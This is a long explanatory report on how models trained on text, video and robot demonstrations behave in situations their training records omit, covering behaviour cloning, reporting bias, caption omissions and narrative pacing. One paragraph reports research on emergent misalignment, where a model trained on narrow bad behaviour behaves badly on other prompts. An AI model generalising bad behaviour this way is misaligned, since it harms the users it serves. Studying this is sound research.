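# How models trained on depictions behave in situations the depictions never show

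## Depictions, demonstrations and the situations they omit

Language models, video models and many robots learn from text, film and recordings of people doing tasks. In this report, a depiction is any such record, and a demonstration is a depiction made to show a learner how to do a task. Because people choose what to record and keep, depictions leave out many situations, some of which models later encounter in use.

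A recipe video ends on the plated dish and leaves out failed attempts and the washing-up. Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) note in *HD-EPIC* that editors typically trim online recipe videos to the crucial steps and often speed them up. Their nine participants wore cameras on every visit to the kitchen for at least three days. In this footage, a recipe took 4 hours 48 minutes on average, from preparation to serving. Nearly all steps (93.1%) needed preparation, which averaged 54.5 seconds, compared with 78.2 seconds for the step itself. One participant could not scrub the food off a saucepan with a brush and switched to the rough side of a sponge.

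Suppose a model trained only on the edited kind of video, or on its written equivalent, has to deal with a burnt pan. A video model has to continue the footage, a language model has to say what to do next, and a robot has to do it. What each does depends on how it learns.

### Learning from records

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token from its predictions, appends it to the text and repeats.

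Video models do much the same with images, learning to produce the frames of a recording from some opening frames or a text description. A video model that also takes an action as input, such as a movement of a robot's gripper, can serve as a world model. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines a world model as a model that predicts how observations or states evolve under candidate actions.

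The simplest way to train a robot from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task, and each state is recorded with the action the person took. A state is the situation at one step, including everything that affects what happens next. The robot's sensors may miss part of the state, so a robot can go through all the motions of washing a cup and leave it dirty. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the current state into an action. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. When the robot runs on its own, each action leads to a new state, in which the policy chooses the next action. One such run is called a rollout. Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the states a system meets in use. A rollout can leave the covered states because small mistakes lead to unfamiliar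 states, where the robot makes more mistakes. This is called compounding error. The same terms apply to a language model. Its state is the text so far, together with any files or programs it is working on, its actions are tokens, and an answer is a rollout.

A pretrained language model continues text, which is of limited use to someone with a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that works over many steps with tools. Some post-training is further imitation, using examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites a comparison in which human raters preferred InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, to the 175-billion-parameter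 GPT-3. Because the model learns from its own attempts, some of which go wrong, reinforcement learning can also cover mistakes that the example answers omit. It still covers only the tasks that developers set up and the outcomes that they score.

Current systems combine several kinds of training. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that combine pretraining on language and images with demonstrations, simulated practice and feedback from real runs. GR-2, one of the systems in the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), learned first from internet video and then from robot recordings. A situation missing from the demonstrations may therefore appear elsewhere in a system's training.

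### What the training loss leaves open

Imitation of this kind minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the record. For behaviour cloning, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives it as an average over the M recorded pairs of state and action:

L(θ) = (1/M) · [ℓ(a₁, f(s₁, θ)) + … + ℓ(a_M, f(s_M, θ))]

Here s₁ is the first recorded state, a₁ is the action the demonstrator took in it, f(s₁, θ) is the output of a policy with parameters θ, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between that output and a₁. Two policies that give the same output in every recorded state have the same loss, even if they act differently in other states. If no recorded state contains a burnt pan, for example, one policy might soak the pan and the other might plate the char. The same argument applies to text and video, with the preceding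 tokens or frames in place of the state. Testing on recordings kept out of training does not distinguish the policies either if those recordings have the same omissions.

A model's behaviour in situations the depictions omit depends on how it generalises, that is, how training on some cases affects its behaviour in others. This is shaped by the network's design, the training procedure, any earlier training and, to some extent, chance.

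In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer, the usual network design for language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define such strings: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt like "abaa" already breaks the order rule, so it has probability zero in the training data, and the loss is the same whatever the model writes next. The model still evened out the counts for 43.7% of such prompts. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, using helpful examples for one and poisoned examples for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the counting rule at very different rates.

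On real robots too, a policy can have low error on held-out demonstrations and still fail at the task. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. Cowling measured each policy's error on 25 demonstrations kept out of training and compared it with the results of 930 rollouts. The policy with the lowest held-out error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts, and in 96% of them the arm never left its rest pose. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure "because the demonstrator always moved". When Cowling cut the idle moments from the start of the training demonstrations, matched Diffusion Policy runs went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, which suggests that the policy had learned to stay still from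 those initial pauses.

The ranking is reversed partly because Cowling scored the policies over different lengths of future action, and longer stretches are harder to predict. But SmolVLA and π0.5, which Cowling scored over the same length, had nearly equal held-out errors at 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11) but succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts. Almost all of that difference came from whether the arm started moving. Four SmolVLA policies that differed only in their random seed, with errors about 1% apart, started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Once the arm was moving, in situations the demonstrations covered, held-out error predicted SmolVLA's success well.

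*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave the problem its usual name, underspecification. Many different predictors do equally well on held-out data, so the test gives no reason to choose one over another. How much this matters varies. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between training conditions and use, reports that model performance varied only slightly more outside the training distribution than inside it (average standard deviations of 2.6% and 2.0%, leaving out two data sets). The paper tentatively suggests that this is because WILDS includes training data from several domains and validation data from outside them, which leaves less room for models to diverge.

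### Five reasons a situation is missing

Instructions often omit steps that are too obvious to state. "Chop the tomato" leaves out getting the tomato, washing it and finding a knife and a board. Perrett and colleagues had to label these steps separately, as preparation. Such omissions are an example of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people mention them.

People also leave out things that are too dull to mention. For *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2020) had 32 people film every visit to their kitchens over at least three days and then narrate the footage. The narrators mentioned opening things more often than closing them. The researchers suggest that this is because people had already turned their attention to their next goal by the time they closed a cupboard. A model trained only on the narration would miss closings that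 the film shows.

Demonstration data sets tend to leave out failures. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) released 22,500 simulated robot demonstrations in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, keeping only episodes that met the success condition. They note that the data therefore do not systematically cover recovery from failure or the states that a learned policy's own errors produce. Video of people making mistakes is also scarce. Researchers studying cooking errors recorded their own data set, *CaptainCook4D* (2023), because they could find no suitable video.

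Demonstrations also omit what happens after the recording ends. *Leveraging VR Robot Games to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks* (2026) describes a virtual-reality game in which players generate robot demonstrations. The game declares success when the object enters the goal zone, then resets the scene after a brief delay. A policy trained on these demonstrations has little information about what to do if the object later rolls out of the zone, or if nobody resets the scene.

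Finally, some situations have not happened yet. Before language models began to operate computers, people had written plenty of fiction and speculation about them doing so, but no one could have written a factual account.

A single situation can be missing for several of these reasons. Washing-up is dull, and it also comes after the recipe video has ended.

### Never shown and rarely shown

A situation that never appears in the data contributes nothing to the training loss. One that makes up a millionth of the data contributes with a weight of one millionth, so a model can handle it badly with almost no effect on its average loss. More data of the same kind will help only with the rare situation. Reizinger and colleagues make this distinction precise. If every possible text has some probability, however small, unlimited data would in principle single out one pattern of behaviour. Even then,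 a model whose loss is extremely close to the minimum can behave quite differently on very improbable prompts. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found a related effect in practice in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Models that differed only in their random seed came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones.

A situation such as a burnt pan may appear in one system's training data and be missing from another's. People write about burnt pans, so a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of them, but the 200 error-free demonstrations used to train a robot policy may not include one.

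Whether something counts as "never shown" also depends on how finely one describes it. Described in full detail, nearly every state a robot encounters is new, since no two kitchens are alike. In the kitchens that Damen and colleagues reserved for testing, 220 of the 634 kinds of action do not occur in the training data, but only one verb and 13 nouns are new. Most of the unseen actions combine a verb and a noun that each appear in the training data, just as a model might have examples of crushing and of cans but none of someone crushing a can.

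Models often cope with cases they have never seen, in large part because they recombine parts they have learned separately. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) reports on a video model whose extra training for vision tasks used only synthetic clips of humans. The model could then also handle real footage and animals. The paper credits what the model had already learned in its large-scale training on video generation. On this account, real footage and animals were missing only from the last stage of training.

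Recombination can also fail, and whether it does depends on more than the training data. In *ViDecide* (2026), video models learned to solve puzzles by generating videos of the solutions. One puzzle was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban puzzles used in training had at most three boxes. On larger puzzles, including Sokoban with four and five boxes, models that generate all the frames together solved almost none, while models that generate one frame after another solved 32–51%. Further training raised the latter range to 38–74%.

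Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly on other prompts as well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's internal activations. In all twelve settings, the closer a test prompt was to the training prompts, the worse the trained model behaved on it. Before training, developers can therefore partly predict how a model will behave outside the training data by checking which situations it represents as similar.

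The closest thing to a direct test of the burnt pan used video models. *Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps, including 114 cooking errors, and cut each clip when the mishap became unavoidable. Four video models then continued the clips, and human reviewers compared a sample of the results with what really happened. Without guidance, the models reproduced the mishap in only 6.8% to 14.0% of the clips on which reviewers reached a verdict, and tended to return to routine activity. Another model then wrote a text warning for each clip from the footage before the cut. With these warnings, Wan-2.7 rose from 14.0% to 62.2%, though with a wide margin of error (46% to 78%), while none of the other models exceeded 19.4%. The warnings also named the likely consequence, so some of the gain is instruction-following. Still, Wan-2.7 could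 evidently generate falls and spills, but without a warning it mostly continued the scene as if nothing were about to go wrong.

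## Facts people do not bother to state

Writers leave out what they expect their readers to know. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described this habit in his maxim of quantity, one of several maxims he thought people follow in conversation. Under this maxim, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who says "I paid for the book" does not add "and then I owned it". The listener infers that from general knowledge, which a model learning from the sentence may not have yet.

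Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, applied Grice's idea to computers that learn from text. At the time, researchers were building databases of general knowledge with programs that extracted claims from text, and they usually treated frequent claims as more likely to be true. Counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006, showed how misleading this can be. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

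Grice's maxim explains why breathing is rare in text. Gordon and Van Durme add that murders and plane crashes come up often because people talk about what they think will interest others. They also point out that some knowledge is hardly ever stated. People rarely write that a solid object cannot be in two places at once, or that you can't grab something out of reach, because they learn such things by handling objects, often before they can talk.

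Text can imply facts that it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. A program that counts explicit statements misses these facts, but a better learner might recover them. Gordon and Van Durme thought that, at worst, reporting bias might limit how much human knowledge a system could learn from text.

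### Tests on small and large language models

The first language models tested on this did poorly. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) used US statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, from blinking to dying. It compared these figures with the scores BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to verbs after openings such as "The person is". The models rated some common actions, including blinking and eating, more accurately than raw word counts did. But they exaggerated rare events even more than the text did, and their estimates were less accurate overall than the counts.

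The choice of training text also seemed to matter. BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because its training data included Wikipedia, which has many articles on dead people. RoBERTa was trained on web text and overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested. When Shwartz and Choi had GPT-2 continue a story in which a man turns on a tap, one sampling method produced "water gushed out of the sink" and another produced "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

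Shwartz and Choi also tried to exploit the traces that Gordon and Van Durme had described. They had models choose the likelier of two outcomes, and added sentences of the "but it didn't break" kind for them to score. Such sentences hint at what was expected to happen, but adding them usually made the choices worse because the models were not sensitive to negation.

Colour is a cleaner test, because researchers can ask people for the right answer. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. In Google's corpus of scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. For the single-colour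 objects, the models' predictions correlated on average at 0.63 with the word counts (1 would mean the colours came in exactly the same order), but at only 0.40 with people's ratings. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits what a model can understand.

A year later, in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material, size and which objects appear together. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and they concluded that performance depended mainly on the data. In one of their examples, the colour most often paired with "penguin" in Wikipedia is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species.

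All of these models were small by later standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the colour test to models with up to 540 billion parameters. They had each model complete a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of the 11 colours. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gives the right answer 43.9% of the time, and none of the small models in the earlier study had beaten that. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 82.3% and the largest PaLM 80.8%. The three sizes of PaLM show the change:

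| PaLM parameters | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.0% | 0.509 | 0.607 |
| 62 billion | 73.2% | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 540 billion | 80.8% | 0.631 | 0.570 |

Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to what people see and slightly further from what books mention. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They counted only colour words directly before an object's name, so they would have missed longer passages that state the usual colour, which the larger models may have memorised. The models may also have learned how writers use "most". Text about green bananas is unlikely to say that most bananas are green, so the word "most" in the prompt may have helped the models answer correctly.

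The examples in the prompt mattered too. Without them, the largest PaLM scored only 53.0% on the same objects. Five examples could not have taught it the colours of nearly 200 objects, so it must have learned many of those colours in training, but it often failed to give them when asked without examples.

### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Events are harder than colours because there are so many combinations of who does what to whom. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested five pretrained models on pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what. In some pairs, one sentence is impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, one is only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model got a pair right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher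 probability. The models averaged 0.96 on the impossible pairs and 0.78 on the unlikely ones, and guessing would score 0.5 on either. People's ratings scored 1.00 and 0.95.

Reporting bias could produce this pattern. How often an event appears in text depends on two things:

frequency in text ≈ frequency in the world × chance that someone mentions it

Suppose that one event is a hundred times as common as another, but people are a hundred times as likely to mention the rarer one. The text then mentions both equally often, and a model that matches the text won't rate the more common event as likelier. Impossible events never happen, so they appear in the text only in fiction and jokes, however interesting they would be. Kauf and colleagues offer this as one explanation of the gap.

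They also discuss a rival explanation, that verbs put general restrictions on the nouns that go with them. Only something animate can buy, so a model that has learned this about "buy" can reject the laptop without knowing anything about teachers. No such rule excludes the boy who tutors his nanny. Their other data do not decide between the two explanations, because both predict a score below 0.96 on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", in which neither sentence breaks such a rule. The models averaged 0.89 on these pairs.

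Kauf and colleagues suggest a test that could help separate the two explanations, using sentences that describe impossible events but break no rule about verbs, such as "The man was killed twice". If models do well because impossible events are missing from text, they should reject this sentence too. If they rely on rules about verbs, they should do worse on it.

Some of the gap has other causes. People also found the unlikely events harder to judge, and the models' probabilities depended heavily on how common the individual words were. Size helped here too, but less than with colours. The largest model, MPT (30 billion parameters), scored 0.84 on the unlikely events, compared with 0.74 for GPT-2. Kauf and colleagues tested only pretrained models, the newest from 2023, so their results do not show what post-training adds.

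### What captions leave out

Models that handle both images and text learn largely from images with captions, and people who write captions follow Grice's maxims too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, predicted from the maxims that captions would omit four kinds of information:

- **Position.** "A cat left of a dog" makes one animal seem more important than the other, and leaves it unclear whose left is meant. Most people would write "a cat and a dog".
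- **Number.** "Six cats" takes more effort to write than "a group of cats", since someone has to count them, and few readers care about the exact number.
- **Absence.** Nobody captions a picture of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots".
- **Time.** Under a photo of a boy throwing a ball, the fact that the ball will fall is too obvious to mention. Anything less obvious is a guess, since the photo does not show it.

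To check the predictions, the researchers searched several data sets for keywords such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". Many of the matches had nothing to do with the picture ("jeans under $25" does not describe a position), so they read 100 matches of each kind in each data set and corrected the counts. The table gives the percentage of entries that contain a keyword, followed by the corrected estimate.

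| Information | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Number | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Absence | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Time | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

LAION-2B contains about two billion image descriptions taken from web pages, so nobody told the writers what to include. The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of them. Paid annotators wrote COCO's captions and were told not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture. Much of LLaVA's data comes from GPT-4, a language model, which left out the same things people do and sometimes wrote "left of" when "right of" was correct.

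Kamath and colleagues then tested whether models trained on such data had the missing skills. Each of the 200 questions about time showed an image with two captions, one placing it before an event and the other after. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers put human performance at 100%. OpenCLIP models, which learn from LAION to match images with captions, scored between 52% and 59%. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, which generate text about an image, scored between 72.5% and 80.5%. On questions about absence, which had four options, the OpenCLIP models scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, much worse than the 25% expected from guessing. They picked captions that named something the object did have, even though the captions said "not".

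The models' errors also fit the explanation. Annotators count small groups but write "several" for large ones, and the models counted small groups more accurately. Captions use "left" and "right" less often than "on" and "under", and the models did worse on them.

Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, amount of training data and length of training. Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fall steeply as models and data grow. Errors on position and time did not fall at all, and errors on absence fell very slightly from a very high level. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help overall. One model trained this way did better than its English-only counterpart on absence but worse on position, time and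 counting, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

### Asking for the missing information

If people leave this information out of captions by habit, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues gave annotators the same 100 images with one of four sets of instructions. Under COCO's instructions, 2 of the 100 captions mentioned time and 2 mentioned absence. Annotators given LLaVA's or Molmo's instructions, which ask for numbers and positions, included more of both but almost never mentioned time (0 captions for LLaVA and 1 for Molmo). When the researchers asked for numbers, positions, time and absence, 44 captions mentioned time and 52 mentioned absence.

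So annotators can supply the information, but each kind has to be asked for separately. When a 50-word minimum was added to COCO's instructions, annotators mentioned number and position about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions mentioned time or absence.

The effect on models is less certain. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set with their instructions, so they tested only counting. They trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples drawn from existing data, of which 39% were questions about numbers, the same share that their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data, with 6.9% counting, raised the score to 50.7%, so the extra counting examples added about four points. The model was still far behind people. They did not train a model on the new captions about time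 or absence.

### When more data helps

Liu and colleagues found that scale overcame much of the bias about colours, while Kamath and colleagues found that it did almost nothing for position and time. These results are compatible because the rest of the data can supply more of the missing information about colours than about position and time.

Many kinds of text can give clues to the usual colour of a banana without containing the words "yellow banana". A writer may compare a jacket to a banana, describe the fruit ripening or complain that the shop had only green ones. Combining these clues helps a model predict text, because the usual colour is relevant to all of these passages. The negation results suggest why model size matters here. Models in 2020 could not use a sentence like "but it didn't break", and a larger model that handles "but" and "not" correctly can learn more from the same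 text.

OpenCLIP has much less to learn from. It learns what "before" looks like from captions that pair the word with a suitable image, and captions about other things help little. Colours carry over from one object to another, since black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but the moment before a game looks nothing like the moment before an exam. The word is also easy to ignore in training, because the model has to pick the right caption for an image from a batch, and the objects in the image are usually enough to do that. Even 0.2% of two billion captions is about four million, so the training data does contain many uses of "before", but the model can reach a low loss without learning what the word means.

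The share of captions that mention time seems to be only part of the explanation. Kamath and colleagues estimate that 0.2% of LAION's captions and 0.3% of Molmo's mention time, and that LLaVA's training data mention it twice as often as Molmo's. Yet Molmo did better than LLaVA on the before-and-after test, and both did far better than OpenCLIP. A likely reason is that LLaVA and Molmo are built on language models, which had already learned from ordinary text what people do before and after a game. Once such a model recognises what is in the picture, it can work out the rest. This would be another case of piecing a fact together from other sources, but the study did not test it.

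The OpenCLIP curves might also change at much larger scales, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from size among small language models, but Liu and colleagues found a large benefit that same year by testing models hundreds of times bigger.

Scale should not help a model learn a fact that nobody records in any form. One example is how hard to press with a sponge to get burnt food off a pan without scratching it. Hardly anyone puts this into words, and a video shows the movement of the hand but not the force. If no text or video depends on the right amount of force, a model cannot learn that amount from more data of the same kind. It could learn it from a different kind of recording, such as one from a robot hand with force sensors.

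A photograph of a banana shows that it is yellow, even if nobody thinks the colour worth mentioning. Paik and colleagues trained small networks to predict objects' colours from the internal representations of several models. On new objects, the predictions from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model. But people also choose what to photograph. Kamath and colleagues noticed that few of their images showed more than two of anything, which limits how much a model can learn about counting, however carefully people write the captions.

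### Where the models of 2026 stand

The newest models that Kamath and colleagues tested date from 2024. The best of them, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, scored 97.0% and 95.0% on the before-and-after test, which leaves little room to measure later progress. Absence was still difficult, with o1 scoring 64.7% and GPT-4o 22.2%. The companies do not publish their training data, so it is unclear how much of the success came from scale and how much from data collected for the purpose.

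A more recent test measures whether models use obvious facts that nobody mentions. When asked whether to walk or drive to get a car washed 50 metres away, Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking because the distance is so short, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,145 similar questions. Each describes a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that make it tempting to calculate an answer. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not then plan as if the idea could work.

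Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. On the questions closest to the car wash, in which a tool lacks something the task requires, GPT-5.5 led with 52.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30.3%.

These figures do not measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. When a strong model answered a question correctly, Wu and colleagues rewrote the question to hide the problem better, and kept the versions that made the model fail. They describe the set as a way to expose weaknesses.

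The results suggest that the models usually have the knowledge. In 44.0% of its answers, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the plan anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the surrounding task, models could often supply it. Simple additions to the prompt also closed much of the gap, with no further training. Similarly, including five examples in the prompt had raised PaLM's score on colour questions from 53.0% to 80.8%.

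Reporting bias may still have contributed, in a way these experiments do not test. People who discuss whether to walk or drive a short distance write about time, weather and parking. They have no reason to write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A model could therefore learn that fact from other text and still see few examples in which the fact determines whether someone should walk or drive.

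## Which events stories tell and which they skip

Writers skip stretches of time as well as facts. A story about a flood might give twenty pages to the night the river rises and one sentence to the months the house takes to dry out. A model trained on such stories gets far more text about the night than about the months.

In 1967 the linguists William Labov and Joshua Waletzky described the parts of the stories people tell about their own lives. *Annotating High-Level Structures of Short Stories and Personal Anecdotes* (Li, Cardier and colleagues, 2017) applies a version of this scheme to an anecdote from the website Quora. The anecdote begins with an abstract, a one-line summary saying that a hedgehog saved the narrator's life. The orientation gives the background, explaining that the narrator used to cycle home from night shifts and take a bend at full speed. In the complicating action,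 the narrator brakes just before the bend to watch a hedgehog. The most reportable event is a truck speeding round the bend with its headlights off. In the resolution, the hedgehog dies. Some stories also have an evaluation, in which the narrator says what the point was, and a coda, a short closing part after which, by Labov's definition, the listener has no reason to ask what happened then.

Labov argued that the whole story is built around its most reportable event, which is the least common event in it and the one that matters most to the people involved. An experience without such an event is hardly worth telling. When Li and colleagues chose 360 stories to annotate, they rejected texts that lacked one. Gordon and Van Durme saw the same preference in word counts, where "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed". This preference also affects which days people tell stories about.

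Li and colleagues also observe that tension builds slowly and drops quickly once the main event is over, in both professional and everyday stories. In the hedgehog story, only four of about 160 words come after the part about the truck. The researchers use "aftermath" for events that happen much later, such as how people went on with their lives. The hedgehog story has no aftermath, so readers never learn whether the narrator took the bend more slowly the next night.

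### How much time a page covers

Narrative theorists distinguish a story's events, in the order they happened, from the way someone tells them. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, trace this distinction back to Aristotle. The telling can move faster or slower than the events. The French critic Gérard Genette called a passage a scene if it takes about as long to read as the events would take to happen. A summary covers weeks or months in a few lines. An ellipsis skips time, as when one chapter ends in March and the next begins in June.

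In *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes*, Underwood (2018) measured how the pace of fiction has changed. Three readers, including Underwood, took 16 passages of about 250 words from each of 90 novels, published over almost three centuries, and estimated how much time went by in each passage. The average fell from several days in the early eighteenth century to about 30 minutes by the twentieth. This is roughly a hundredfold drop, or 70-fold after correcting for having sampled the openings and endings of novels more heavily. When the readers judged the same passages, their estimates correlated at 0.78. Underwood (2023) reports in *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction* that a later model based on word counts found the same trend across thousands of books.

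A novelist describing the three weeks after a crisis would need seven pages at three days a page, but about a thousand at 30 minutes a page. A thousand pages is too many, so a modern novelist has to summarise the weeks or skip them.

Underwood found that ellipses, or skips in time, became more common in the twentieth century but stayed rare, which suggests that novels often cover long periods by summarizing them. Still, a novel can skip a year in a single chapter break, which a sample of 16 short passages would usually miss. Underwood also did not compare the pages before a novel's climax with those after it. The conclusion that fiction gives little space to the weeks after a crisis therefore rests on fiction's general pace and the way stories end, rather than on a direct count.

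A model can learn something from a summary. "By spring the house was dry" implies that drying out a house takes months, but it does not describe an ordinary day in the second week, when someone empties the dehumidifier and rings the insurer again. According to Underwood, the slower pages of fiction contain more physical description, so the detail tends to go to the moments that writers treat as scenes.

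Other writing may fill some of the gap, such as forum questions about damp walls and builders' guides to drying them. Underwood's data showed no clear slowing in biographies, although the sample was small and varied. How much a model can learn about the quiet weeks therefore depends on how much of its training text is stories, and on what kind of stories they are.

### Conflict in web text

In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) examined Dolma, an open pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens. They rated about 400 short passages by hand, had a language model rate 25,000 more, and used those ratings to train a small classifier, which they ran on about 13 million three-sentence passages. One rating, from 1 to 5, was for conflict, meaning how central opposition or tension is to the passage.

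Most passages scored close to 1 for conflict and for characters' emotions, thoughts and changes of state. The sample deliberately over-represents narrative, so the full collection probably contains even less conflict. Reddit posts and the old books in Project Gutenberg scored high on conflict, and Wikipedia scored low.

Most web text, then, is not dramatic. But a model given half a short story has to predict how the story continues, and manuals and encyclopedia articles are of little use for that. Its predictions should depend more on the fiction and personal anecdotes it was trained on.

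### What models write before and after post-training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tested this on OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The base model has had only pretraining. The developers then trained it on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check.

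The researchers took 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019 and cut each one at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through. Each version of OLMo wrote five continuations from every cut. A classifier then labeled each sentence with one main emotion, and the researchers compared the results with the original endings.

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
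|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, but after post-training it wrote less than half as much as they did. Sadness and warmth changed much less after the first stage of post-training.

The stories also became more even with each stage of training. Human authors stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another. Li and colleagues measured this by calculating how far apart consecutive sentences were in meaning and dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result was 0.105 for human authors, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after training on example answers and 0.081 after the last stage.

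Part of the first drop may come from the prompts, because the base model received only the story so far, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. This difference does not affect the later drop, from 0.089 to 0.081, because those versions all received the same instruction.

Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the base model wrote so much conflict because emotionally charged genres are over-represented in web text. Johnson and colleagues found a low average for conflict, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. But they also found high scores for Reddit and Gutenberg, so a version limited to stories could still be right.

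The researchers also compared base and post-trained versions of three other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On the *New Yorker* stories, post-training reduced the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 55–68% to 33–39%, slightly below the human figure of 41%. OLMo's share also fell, but to about half the human level.

A post-trained model can write even calmer stories when its prompt gives it less to work from than half a *New Yorker* story. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for a "potential" Norwegian story, a potential Angolan story and so on, collecting 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. They counted words across the whole set and read a selection closely, including the American and Norwegian stories.

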